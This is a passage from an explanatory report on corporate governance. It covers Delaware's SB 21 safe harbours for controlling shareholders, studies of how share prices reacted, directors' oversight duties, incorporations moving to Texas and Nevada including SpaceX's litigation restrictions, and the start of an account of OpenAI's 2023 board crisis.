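- the independent shareholders were well informed;
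- nobody coerced their vote.

Lawyers disagreed about whether other kinds of deal needed both approvals until the *Match Group* case settled the question in April 2024. The case arose from Match's separation from its controlling shareholder, the internet company IAC, on terms that some Match shareholders considered unfair. Dechert's *In Long-Awaited Match Decision, Delaware Supreme Court Expands MFW Requirements* (2024) explains that the *MFW* conditions now applied to every kind of conflicted deal with a controller. Every member of the committee had to be independent, not just most of them.

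### Founder agreements and the Moelis case

Two months earlier, another ruling had unsettled founders who relied on contracts for control. Shortly before the investment bank Moelis & Company listed in 2014, its founder, Ken Moelis, signed an agreement with the bank that required its board to get his consent for 18 kinds of decision, from issuing shares to appointing senior officers. In February 2024, Vice Chancellor Laster held that most of the agreement was invalid because it gave Moelis power over running the company, which is the board's job by statute. Moelis could have put such limits in the charter, where investors must approve any later change, but he had put them in a private contract.

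The legislature responded within months by adding Section 122(18) to the corporation statute. Since August 2024, this section has let a board sign contracts that give a shareholder a veto over the board's decisions, without any charter provision. In January 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling because the shareholder who challenged the agreement had sued too late.

### What Senate Bill 21 provides

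Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025), became law on March 25, 2025. It recognises three kinds of controlling shareholder. The first holds a majority of the votes. The second has a right, by contract or otherwise, to choose a majority of the board. The third holds at least one-third of the votes and has managerial authority, which together must give that person power equivalent to a majority holder's. Several people can form a control group if an agreement or understanding gives them such power jointly.

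Zuckerberg, with about 61% of Meta's votes, is a controller under any definition. Musk held 21.9% of Tesla, well below the one-third threshold, when McCormick found that he controlled it for purposes of his 2018 pay plan. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with 27.4% and 25.3% of Alphabet's votes, would also fall short of the threshold unless a court found an understanding between them.

Lawyers dispute whether someone outside the statute's definition can still count as a controller under the older case law. Some law professors had proposed that they can, a reading that *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls "jaw-dropping". The statute's text goes against that reading, since it provides that "no person shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting the new criteria.

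For most deals with a controller, SB 21 creates a safe harbour that requires only one approval. This can come from a committee of at least two directors, if the board has judged each of them disinterested and has given the committee power to negotiate and reject the deal. The committee must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Alternatively, the independent shareholders can approve the deal in an informed and uncoerced vote. Only votes cast count, so if they own 500 million shares but vote 200 million, just over 100 million votes in favour are enough. Freezeouts and other going-private deals still need both approvals.

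| Approval the deal received | Ordinary deal before SB 21 | Ordinary deal under SB 21 | Going-private deal under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Controller must prove fairness | Controller must prove fairness | Controller must prove fairness |
| Committee only | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Safe harbour | No safe harbour |
| Independent shareholders only | Plaintiff must prove unfairness | Safe harbour | No safe harbour |
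| Both | Business judgment rule | Safe harbour | Safe harbour |

SB 21 also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence. If the board of a listed company finds that a director is independent of both the company and the controller under the stock exchange's tests, courts must presume that the director is disinterested. A shareholder can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts" about a material interest or relationship. Showing that the controller nominated or elected the director is not enough. Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) reports that Vice Chancellor Lori Will has since read the presumption broadly and applied it outside the statute's provisions on conflicted transactions.

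The act also narrows shareholders' right to inspect company records. Shareholders can normally see formal documents, such as board minutes, papers given to directors, annual accounts and directors' independence questionnaires. To get other records, such as emails, a shareholder must usually show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. The rules are somewhat looser if the company has no minutes or other basic records.

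Before they sue, shareholders will now struggle to obtain evidence like Marc Andreessen's 2016 texts coaching Zuckerberg. They can still demand such messages once a lawsuit reaches the evidence-gathering stage, but they may need the messages to get that far.

A less noticed clause exempts controllers from paying damages for carelessness when they act as controllers. In a January 2024 case about the retailer Sears Hometown, Laster had held that controllers must not knowingly, or through gross negligence, harm the company when they vote their shares. Shareholders can still seek damages for deliberate harm, but no longer for gross negligence alone.

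### One deal under both sets of rules

Suppose the founder and chief executive of a listed robotics company has 40% of its votes and 15% of its cash-flow rights. The founder also owns a private chip designer worth $2 billion, and the robotics company agrees to buy it for $3 billion. The founder receives $1 billion too much and bears $150 million of the loss as a shareholder, so the founder gains $850 million and the other shareholders lose $850 million.

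A committee of three directors approves the purchase without a shareholder vote. All three pass the stock exchange's independence tests, but one has spent holidays with the founder for 20 years.

Under the old rules, a court would probably have treated the founder as a controller. The purchase had only one of the two approvals, so entire fairness would have applied. The friendship could have disqualified the committee, leaving the founder to prove that $3 billion was a fair price. A founder who failed might have had to repay the company $1 billion. Many defendants would have settled rather than take that risk.

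Under SB 21, the founder is probably still a controller, but the committee's approval is enough to protect the deal. The court presumes that the friend is disinterested, since the exchanges' specific tests concern jobs, payments and family ties more than friendship. Even if a shareholder overcomes that presumption, the other two directors' votes are enough. The court doesn't consider whether $3 billion was fair unless the shareholder can show that the committee lacked important facts, acted in bad faith or was grossly negligent. Overpaying by half might suggest negligence, but a valuation from an investment bank would help the committee rebut that.

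If the founder had only 30% of the votes, the statute would treat the purchase as an ordinary conflict involving a director or officer. Approval by disinterested directors alone would again be enough, even if the founder wanted to buy out all the other shareholders, because the statute requires two approvals only for controllers as it defines them.

### The case for and against

SB 21's sponsor, State Senator Bryan Townsend, told Delaware Call (2025) that the bill "wasn't at all about Elon Musk" and responded to a series of corporate announcements in January and February 2025. But Bell, Kristy and two other lawyers at the firm Fenwick write in *Open for Business* that the legislature acted largely because of McCormick's ruling on Musk's pay, which had led several companies to leave the state. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), lawyers from firms that represented Meta, Musk and Tesla attended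 meetings about the bill in February 2025.

Pacces makes the best case for the law. He builds on Goshen and Hamdani's idea that a founder may see value that nobody else can verify. A company might benefit from buying its founder's other business, but a judge who reviews the price years later can't easily tell that deal from a theft. If every such purchase risks a trial, founders will avoid good deals as well as bad ones, and shareholders' lawyers can extract settlements by pointing to a conflict of interest. Pacces therefore prefers courts to examine how a company approved a deal rather than its terms. He thinks minority shareholders remain protected because judges still decide whether an approval met the statute's conditions.

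That protection depends on how well one approval works without the other. A committee can bargain over the price, but its members may owe their seats to the controller. Independent shareholders don't depend on the controller for a job, but they can only accept or reject the proposed deal. Under *MFW*, each approval made up for a weakness in the other, whereas SB 21 lets the controller choose either one. The evidence about Tesla's directors suggests that the committee's approval will often be easier to get.

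Manabat argues that the new procedures ignore the special dangers of dealing with a controller, and that founders can use contracts to avoid being defined as one. A founder with 20% of the votes could use a Moelis-style agreement to obtain vetoes over a company's budget, borrowing and senior appointments without being a controlling shareholder under SB 21. *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) identifies the same gap, noting that the legislature defined control by the power to elect a board, only months after it had let companies sign away much of a board's authority.

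Some of the fiercest participants in the debate over SB 21 had money at stake. In the *Joint Letter to Delaware General Assembly from Shareholders Counsel* (2025), law firms that represent investors called the bill "a dangerous and radical change". They were responding to the president of Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware firm that often defends companies, who had called its changes common sense. Shareholders' lawyers earn fees from the suits that SB 21 discourages, while corporate lawyers and the state lose business when companies leave Delaware.

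### What happened to share prices

If SB 21 makes it easier for controllers to take money from other shareholders, shares in Delaware companies should have lost value when investors learned of the bill. Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, tested this with an event study. They used statistical models to predict each company's return around February 18, 2025, the first trading day after the bill became public, and subtracted the predicted return from the actual one to get the "abnormal return". They compared the abnormal returns of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest American companies incorporated elsewhere.

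The Delaware companies' abnormal returns were about 1.4% lower, a loss of roughly $700 billion in market value. The losses were larger where a controller was more likely to benefit from the new rules. Companies with a shareholder or group holding more than 15% of the votes did about 1.5% worse than other Delaware companies, and dual-class companies did about 2.3% worse than single-class ones. Khoo and Tallarita found little or no reaction to the *Match Group* ruling, although SB 21's supporters had presented that ruling as a problem. After the bill appeared, actively managed funds also cut their holdings of Delaware companies relative to index funds.

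A second event study found no effect. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Did SB21’s Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025), the economists Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff compared the returns of Delaware companies in the S&P 500 with those of the index's other companies from the bill's introduction to its signing. The difference was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between dual-class and single-class Delaware companies. The economists acknowledge that their analysis is simple and lacks the usual controls. Ordinary price movements over more than five weeks could easily hide a loss of 1.4%, and the S&P 500 leaves out many smaller companies with controlling shareholders.

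Seven law professors who defended the legislature's power to pass SB 21 attacked Khoo and Tallarita's study more directly. Cunningham, Grundfest and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Corporate Law Professors as Amici Curiae*, argue that:

- investors might have been disappointed that the bill did not go further, for example by limiting lawyers' fees;
- the Delaware companies differed from the comparison group in their economic characteristics;
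- the market had expected some such law, so the announcement was not a clean surprise;
- other economic news came out that week, and the Nasdaq index fell 7.5% between February 19 and 27.

The last point is the most serious because technology companies are more likely than others to have dual-class shares, so a sell-off in technology shares could produce the same pattern of losses as fear of controllers. How much this matters depends on how many days the measurement covers. Khoo and Tallarita report similar results for different periods and different methods of adjusting for risk, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't exclude it. Their study is the better of the two and suggests that investors disliked SB 21, but the dollar figure is much less certain than it looks.

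### The constitutional challenge

The professors filed their brief in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a case very similar to the hypothetical chip purchase. In April 2024, the power company Clearway Energy, Inc. bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder for $117 million (Mondaq, *SB 21 Survives*). A committee of directors approved the purchase, but shareholders did not vote on it (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law*, 2025). Under the *Match Group* ruling, a court would have had to consider whether the price was fair.

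Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, sued on May 6, 2025, claiming that the company had overpaid. But SB 21 applies to past deals as well as new ones, except where someone had sued or demanded records by February 17, 2025. Rutledge sued too late for this exception, so he argued that the law violated Delaware's constitution by taking away the Court of Chancery's historic power to grant remedies and by destroying a claim he already had.

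The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments on February 27, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments*. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear these claims and decide whether a deal qualifies for the safe harbour. In their view, the legislature had only changed the rules the court applies, as it did in the 1980s when it let charters excuse directors from damages for carelessness. They also found that Rutledge, who could still sue under the new standard, had no property right in the old law continuing, as Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*.

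The justices did not decide whether Clearway had overpaid or whether its committee met SB 21's conditions. They discussed the new definition of a controlling shareholder, although neither question before them depended on it. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) says their language suggests, though not definitively, that the definition replaces the older case law entirely.

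### The duty of oversight

A controller who sincerely believes in a dangerous product and releases it has made no deal with the company, so shareholders need other grounds for suing. The most likely is that the directors failed in their duty of oversight. This is known as a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Court of Chancery case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over unlawful payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

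In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors breach their duty of oversight if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore its reports. Either way, they must have acted in bad faith, knowing that they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. Bad faith counts as disloyalty, so a charter can't excuse directors from paying damages for it.

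Judges dismiss most oversight suits before shareholders can gather much evidence, and the rest usually settle. The best-known exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), about the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for discussing the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only food, and the parties later settled for $60 million. Boeing's directors settled a similar suit for $237.5 million in 2021, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people. The privacy suit that Meta's directors settled for $190 million was also based on the duty of oversight.

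Blue Bell is the closest parallel for a frontier developer. If a developer's board had never arranged to hear about dangerous capabilities or security failures, and one of its models then contributed to a disaster, shareholders would have a serious claim. They might also find the evidence for it, because SB 21 still lets them inspect board minutes, and minutes that never mention safety would help their case. Proving that directors had received warnings and ignored them would be harder, since that evidence is more likely to be in emails.

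The claim is much weaker if the board listened to its safety staff and released the model anyway. Courts treat how much risk to take as a business judgment, as long as the company obeys the law. In 2022, the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight suit against directors of the software company SolarWinds, whose product hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. The directors had supervised cybersecurity poorly, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors broke any law or acted in bad faith.

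Regulation therefore matters a lot in these suits. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. A board that knowingly let its company break such a law would face a far greater risk of liability than one that lawfully approved a reckless release.

Vice Chancellor Will's broad reading of the independence presumption could make oversight suits even harder. They are derivative suits, so the shareholder must first show that too few directors could judge impartially whether the company should sue. The company must also have suffered a loss, and people injured by a model would receive nothing from the suit.

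## Are states competing to protect controllers, and what did SpaceX gain in Texas?

An American company can choose any state's corporate law, wherever it does business. Its founders pick a state when they file the first charter, and the company can move later if its board and shareholders approve. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts across the country apply that state's law to disputes among the company's shareholders, directors and officers. SpaceX, for example, was a Delaware company until February 2024, although it built its rockets in other states.

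States want this business because it brings in money at little cost. Delaware charges companies an annual franchise tax, and its lawyers earn fees from the companies' disputes. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit* reports that the travel site TripAdvisor paid Delaware about $250,000 for 2022 and expected to pay Nevada less than $2,000 a year. The saving is trivial for a large company, but Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later* points out that Delaware's government depends heavily on the tax. Texas and Nevada don't rely on such fees in the same way. Their legislators presumably also want headquarters, legal work and the goodwill of business owners.

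### Do states race to the bottom?

Lawyers have argued for half a century over whether this competition improves the law. In 1974, William Cary, a former chairman of the SEC, described Delaware as the leader of a "race for the bottom". He argued that because managers decide where to incorporate, a state that wants fees has a reason to please them at shareholders' expense. Ralph Winter, a law professor and later a federal judge, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in companies incorporated in states with laws that harmed shareholders. Those companies would find it harder to raise money and would become cheap takeover targets, so managers who wanted to keep their jobs would choose states with better laws.

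Studies of share values have not settled whether Delaware law makes companies more valuable. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies had a higher Tobin's *q* than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the difference had disappeared by the late 1990s and had never existed at large companies.

In 1992, Lucian Bebchuk took a position between the two. He argued that states compete well where managers and shareholders want the same thing, such as a quick way to complete a merger, but badly on rules that decide how much insiders can take from everyone else, because the insiders choose the state. His argument is strongest for controllers. A founder with most of the votes need not fear a takeover, and a profitable listed company seldom needs to sell new shares, so both pressures in Winter's argument are weak.

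### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas and Nevada both amended their corporate law in May 2025, two months after Delaware made its own more favorable to controllers. The table compares the rules that matter most when a shareholder wants to sue.

| | Delaware | Texas | Nevada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors' liability | A charter can excuse damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty | Plaintiff must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers | Plaintiff must prove fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law |
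| Minimum stake for a derivative suit | None at ordinary companies | A listed company may require up to 3% of its shares | None |
| Inspecting records | Mainly formal documents; emails only in unusual cases | Six months' ownership or a 5% stake; most emails and texts excluded | A 15% stake for financial records; listed companies that file federal reports are exempt |
| Juries | The Court of Chancery has none | A company may waive them | A company may waive them |

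The difference in liability matters most to a controller who is also a director. Under Delaware law, a director who profits from an unfair deal may have to pay damages even without proof that they meant to cheat. Texas and Nevada usually require something close to proof of bad intent. Nevada also reduced the duties of controlling shareholders. *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal, 2026) explains that a controller's only duty there is to avoid using "undue influence" to induce a director or officer to breach a duty.

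Texas's main statute, Senate Bill 29, also bars judges from using other states' law to change the plain meaning of its text. This closes off borrowing from Delaware, the usual way to fill gaps in a young body of corporate law. Disputes go to the Texas Business Court, which opened in September 2024. The governor appoints its judges for two-year terms, so companies can't be sure who will interpret the new rules in a few years.

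A separate 2025 Texas law lets listed companies restrict shareholder proposals. At a company that opts in, a shareholder must own $1 million or 3% of the voting shares, hold them for at least six months before the meeting, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The federal rule adopted in 2020 required as little as $2,000 of shares, held for three years. Many of the proposals on voting rights and AI at Meta and Alphabet would have been too expensive to bring under the Texas rule, even for shareholders who met the ownership test.

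### Who has left Delaware

Jetley and Mulford counted moves by listed companies worth more than $250 million. In 2022 and 2023, five moved to Delaware and one left. From January 2024, when McCormick cancelled Musk's Tesla pay award, to June 2025, five moved to Delaware and 16 left. Ten of those 16 had a shareholder with at least a third of the votes. Tesla went to Texas, and the file-storage company Dropbox and the advertising company Trade Desk went to Nevada.

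According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, about 49 listed Delaware companies proposed reincorporating elsewhere between January 2024 and March 2026, most of them founder-led or controlled. The firm has an interest here, since some of its partners helped write Texas's statute, but its description of the companies agrees with Jetley and Mulford's.

Shareholders have approved most of these moves, but a controller's own votes usually count towards the result. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, whose insiders hold super-voting shares, moved to Texas in December 2025 with the support of about 78% of its votes. That total doesn't show how outside shareholders voted. Shareholders who object get little help from the courts. In February 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court applied the deferential business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada because the company was not trying to escape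 an existing claim.

Most companies incorporated in Delaware have stayed there. Two-thirds of the Fortune 500 were incorporated in the state in 2024, according to Chekroun and colleagues, and new incorporations rose in 2025. Private companies pay about two-thirds of the state's franchise tax and have shown little sign of leaving.

New listings are a more worrying sign for Delaware. Foley & Lardner puts the state's share of American IPOs at about 62% in 2025, down from between 80% and 93% over the previous decade. Nevada had about 17% and Texas about 4%. Jetley and Mulford found a much smaller decline up to June 2025, but they left out SPACs and companies worth less than $250 million, so part of the fall may have come from small offerings. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, has moved to Nevada and urged other companies to leave Delaware.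 This could influence where new start-ups incorporate.

Chekroun and colleagues expect Delaware to keep companies with scattered shareholders while controlled companies go to Texas and Nevada. The departures so far fit that forecast, but Exxon Mobil's 2026 proposal to move from New Jersey to Texas doesn't, because Exxon has no controller. The overall pattern still suggests that states are competing for controllers in particular, and Delaware's Senate Bill 21 was partly an attempt to keep them.

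### Musk's votes at SpaceX

In February 2026, SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, which already owned the social network X. Musk controlled both sides of the merger. In June, SpaceX sold 638.9 million shares to the public at $135 each, raising about $86 billion. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026) confirms that its new charter and bylaws took effect on June 15.

Reports of Musk's holding differ because they use different dates and count different shares. In April, The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported that he held about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 3, put his voting power after the offering at 82.4%, or 84.4% if he exercised all the share options then available to him. Based on that filing's share counts, his cash-flow rights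 fell from about 42% before the offering to about 40% after it.

Those percentages of the cash-flow rights leave out 1.3 billion ten-vote shares that Musk has not yet earned. According to *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (Ervine, 2026), a billion of them depend on SpaceX reaching a series of market values and establishing a permanent colony of a million people on Mars. The other 300 million replaced an award he held at xAI, and they depend on SpaceX's market value and on data centres in space. Musk can already vote all of these shares, whereas at Tesla he can't vote his award shares until he meets the targets. *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* (Chatman, 2026) quotes Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, as saying that Musk had "found a way to hack the normal rules of corporate organization".

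Musk doesn't need the votes from his unearned shares today, since he would have about 78% without them. They would matter if he sold his other shares. The unearned shares carry 13 billion votes, and all the other shares in SpaceX number about 11.9 billion. If Musk sold every share he has earned, and the other holders of ten-vote shares sold or converted theirs, everyone else would have one vote per share. He would still have about 52% of the votes, all from shares he might never earn. SpaceX would have to issue more than a billion new one-vote shares to end that majority. Even if the other holders kept their ten-vote shares, he would have most of that class and could elect a majority of the board.

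Musk now holds more than 90% of the ten-vote class, and only that class can remove him from his posts. SpaceX can issue new ten-vote shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. It can also issue up to 10 billion non-voting shares, though none existed when it listed.

SpaceX told investors it intended to use some of the exemptions from independence rules that controlled companies can claim. Its directors include Antonio Gracias and Ira Ehrenpreis, who both sat on the Tesla board that approved Musk's 2018 pay plan. The day after the offering closed, SpaceX's board filled a vacancy with Roelof Botha, whom SpaceX (2026) classes as independent. Botha was once chief financial officer of PayPal, which Musk co-founded.

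### What Delaware would also have allowed

Musk did not need Texas for most of this. Delaware allows ten-vote shares, non-voting shares and directors elected by one class, and its statute probably allows a charter to limit who can dismiss the chief executive. The controlled-company exemption comes from the stock exchange.

Delaware also lets companies waive their claim to business opportunities, and critics dislike the waiver in SpaceX's charter. Ordinarily, a director who learns of a deal that would suit the company must offer it to the company first. SpaceX has given up that right for many opportunities, and Musk is allowed to run businesses that compete with it. If he heard that a chip design company was for sale, he could generally buy it himself or pass the deal to Tesla.

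A business opportunity belongs to SpaceX if it comes to Musk expressly and solely in his role as a SpaceX officer or director. Bebchuk and Kastiel therefore slightly overstate his freedom when they write, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, that he could take any opportunity presented to the company. But Musk leads several companies, and a seller who approaches him will seldom specify which one they have in mind.

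### What Texas added

Texas law mainly gives SpaceX protection from shareholder lawsuits. Under the company's bylaws, only shareholders who hold at least 3% of the shares, alone or as a group, can bring a derivative suit. A 3% stake was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. By contrast, Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's pay in Delaware.

The ownership table in SpaceX's filing lists only one holder above 3% besides Musk, a group of funds run by Gracias. Large institutions could combine their stakes, but they would have to agree to sue a chief executive whom many of them consider irreplaceable. SpaceX reported that a federal court had upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

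Shareholders who reached 3% would then face Texas's standard of liability. Suppose SpaceX paid $15 billion for a private company that Musk wholly owned and that was worth $5 billion. He would receive $10 billion too much and bear about $4 billion of the loss through his SpaceX shares, leaving the other shareholders $6 billion worse off. If a properly independent committee approved the purchase, Delaware would now protect it too. The two states differ most without such approval. Delaware would then require Musk to prove that the deal was fair, while Texas would require the shareholders to prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

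SpaceX says its audit committee will review most deals with insiders. Texas law also lets a company ask a court, at the start of a deal, to rule that the directors reviewing it are independent. Anyone who disputes that ruling later needs new facts. The ruling would come before shareholders had seen how the committee behaved. In Tesla's case, the evidence about its directors emerged only after years of litigation.

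SpaceX already faces this risk because it does business with Musk's other companies and his associates. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had committed more than three-quarters of the offering's proceeds in advance. Some would buy radio spectrum from the satellite company EchoStar, and some would repay debt held by X Corp, xAI's investors and Valor Equity Partners, which is Gracias's firm. These payments may be fair, but very few shareholders could ask a court to review them.

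The 3% threshold also applies to oversight suits. If one of xAI's models contributed to a disaster, and SpaceX's directors had ignored warnings about it, an ordinary shareholder could not sue them on the company's behalf.

SpaceX has also adopted the Texas restrictions on shareholder proposals. In its warning to investors, it mentions only the 3% test, not the $1 million alternative in the statute. Anyone who wants to put forward a proposal must also solicit holders of 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk have less than 18% combined, so soliciting him is unavoidable.

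### Arbitration and the end of class actions

When a company deceives investors about its business, they usually bring a class action rather than a derivative suit. In a class action, a few people sue for the losses of everyone affected. Suppose a false statement costs SpaceX's investors $20 a share. Someone with 100 shares would lose $2,000, far less than the cost of a securities case. The total loss on the shares sold in the offering would be $12.8 billion, enough to pay for lawyers and expert witnesses if the investors can sue together.

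SpaceX's bylaws forbid them from doing so. They also waive juries and send shareholder disputes through a sequence of forums:

1. Every dispute starts in the Texas Business Court.
2. If a court finally decides that a claim can't be heard there, the claim goes to private arbitration in Houston.
3. If a court decides that the arbitration clause is unenforceable, the claim goes to the federal court in Houston, or to a local state court if the federal court lacks jurisdiction.

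Arbitration is formally the second choice, after the Texas court. But Mohsen Manesh, a law professor at the University of Oregon, argues in Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) that the most important claims will end up in arbitration. Federal law gives federal courts exclusive jurisdiction over the main kind of securities-fraud claim, so the Texas court probably can't hear it. SpaceX says shareholders can waive this rule, but admits that no court has tested its position. Investors lose the ability to bring a class action whether their claims go to the Texas court or to arbitration.

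The arbitration is much like a trial, with rules of evidence, written reasons and a right of appeal. If investors bring more than three similar claims within three years, the others must wait until the first is over. Its result doesn't bind the other investors, so each must then bring a separate case.

For decades, the SEC kept mandatory arbitration clauses out of new listings. A lawyer writing for Consumer Finance Monitor recalls that about 30 years ago, SEC staff made a client of his remove one before it could sell shares. On September 17, 2025, the SEC announced that such a clause would no longer hold up an offering, but it took no position on whether courts should enforce one. A month earlier, a new provision had taken effect in Delaware that in practice forbids these clauses. To go public with one, SpaceX therefore needed both the SEC's change of policy and a state other than Delaware.

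Courts may still strike down parts of the scheme. The Supreme Court has often upheld bans on class actions within arbitration agreements, but there is little case law on a ban that also applies in ordinary courts. Judges may also ask whether people agree to arbitrate merely by buying a share. The bylaws don't bind the SEC, which can bring its own fraud cases.

### What the critics say

Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that investors can believe Musk is the best person to run SpaceX, and that he will make it as valuable as possible, and still worry about how he will divide that value between himself and everyone else. He was 54 when SpaceX listed, and nothing in the charter ends his control at 74 or 84. If he died, control would probably pass to heirs or trustees whom the prospectus does not name. He has also not committed to spending any particular amount of time on SpaceX.

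Public pension funds have similar objections. In May 2026, the comptrollers of New York State and New York City and the California pension fund CalPERS wrote to SpaceX, calling its governance "novel and extreme". The Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) asked for a sunset clause that would give every share one vote within seven years.

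The Council also raised the problem of tracing shares. Investors can fairly easily recover losses caused by a false statement in an offering document, but only if they can prove that their shares came from that offering. Proving this is simple while early investors are barred from selling, usually for 180 days. SpaceX let many of them start selling much earlier, soon after its second-quarter results. Once their shares mix with the new ones, later buyers can hardly ever prove where theirs came from.

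### Did buyers agree to these terms?

SpaceX disclosed all of this before it sold any shares. Chatman (2026) argues in *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* that American securities law mostly requires companies to tell investors the truth, then lets investors decide what to buy. If SpaceX's terms are bad, investors can stay away or pay less. On this view, a regulator who banned the terms would stop adults from making a choice they understand.

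The defence is stronger for SpaceX than for companies that change state after listing. SpaceX's public investors could see the Texas terms before they bought, whereas people who bought Coinbase shares before 2025 bought into a Delaware company that later moved to Texas. Some investors also appear to accept such terms willingly. In 2025, Tesla's shareholders rejected proposals to limit the company's use of Texas's new laws.

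If buyers pay less because of bad terms, the existing owners bear the cost, which should give them a reason to choose better ones. Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, show why this may not work at SpaceX. Suppose the terms are worth $100 million to Musk personally but reduce the company's value by $200 million. With 40% of the equity, he loses $80 million and still comes out $20 million ahead. The other early investors lose $120 million. The new shareholders may have paid a fair price, but the terms still destroy value. (Bebchuk was an expert witness in the lawsuit over Musk's 2018 pay.)

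The defence also depends on buyers being able to estimate what the terms will cost them. They could read the 3% rule but could not know which deals Musk would later make with his other companies, or how much time he would spend on those companies. Khoo and Tallarita's study of Senate Bill 21 suggests that markets react to changes in controllers' legal protection, but no comparable study isolates the effect of SpaceX's terms on its price.

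Index funds are the hardest case for the defence, as Chatman acknowledges, because they can't avoid the companies in their index. A fund with $100 billion in an index where SpaceX makes up 2% must hold $2 billion of its stock, even if its managers signed a letter against the company's governance. An employer or a public pension board chose the fund for many of the people whose savings are in it.

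Savers who own SpaceX through index funds have not consented to its governance in any ordinary sense, but they may still pay a fair price. An index fund buys at the market price, so if other investors will only pay less for SpaceX because of its governance, the fund pays less too. This protection weakens when much of the demand comes from funds that must buy at any price. SpaceX sold only about 5% of its shares in the offering, which makes its price more sensitive to such buying. Many indices reduce this effect by basing a company's weight only on the shares available for trading.

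Index providers could refuse to include companies with terms like SpaceX's. S&P kept newly listed companies with unequal voting rights out of its main American indices from 2017 until 2023, when it dropped the rule.

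## Why could OpenAI's board not make its firing of Sam Altman stick?

Sam Altman had none of the legal protections that Elon Musk has at SpaceX. In November 2023 he owned no shares in OpenAI, and a majority of its directors could dismiss him at any time. Four of them did so on Friday, November 17. By late Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

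### A board with full legal power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit that could raise money from investors in return for a capped profit. The nonprofit's board controlled both. OpenAI (2023) called the nonprofit "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" when it announced Altman's dismissal.

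The nonprofit had no shareholders who could vote the directors out. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no board seat and, as one of its executives later testified, "zero voting rights", according to court records reviewed by GeekWire. It did have a contractual veto over some major decisions. Venture investors such as Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures had no vote either. Altman controlled no shareholder votes and the independent directors owned no equity in the company, so OpenAI's design removed two causes of the board deference found at Tesla.

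| Director | Main role | Signed the dismissal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No | Chief executive; back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | No | President, without a board seat |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Yes | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | Left the board |
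| Helen Toner | Researcher at a Georgetown University centre | Yes | Left the board |

Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, so four votes became enough to remove Altman.

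He gave that deposition in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn towards profit, which went to trial in spring 2026. The judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case put sworn testimony and hundreds of private messages about the crisis on the public record.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

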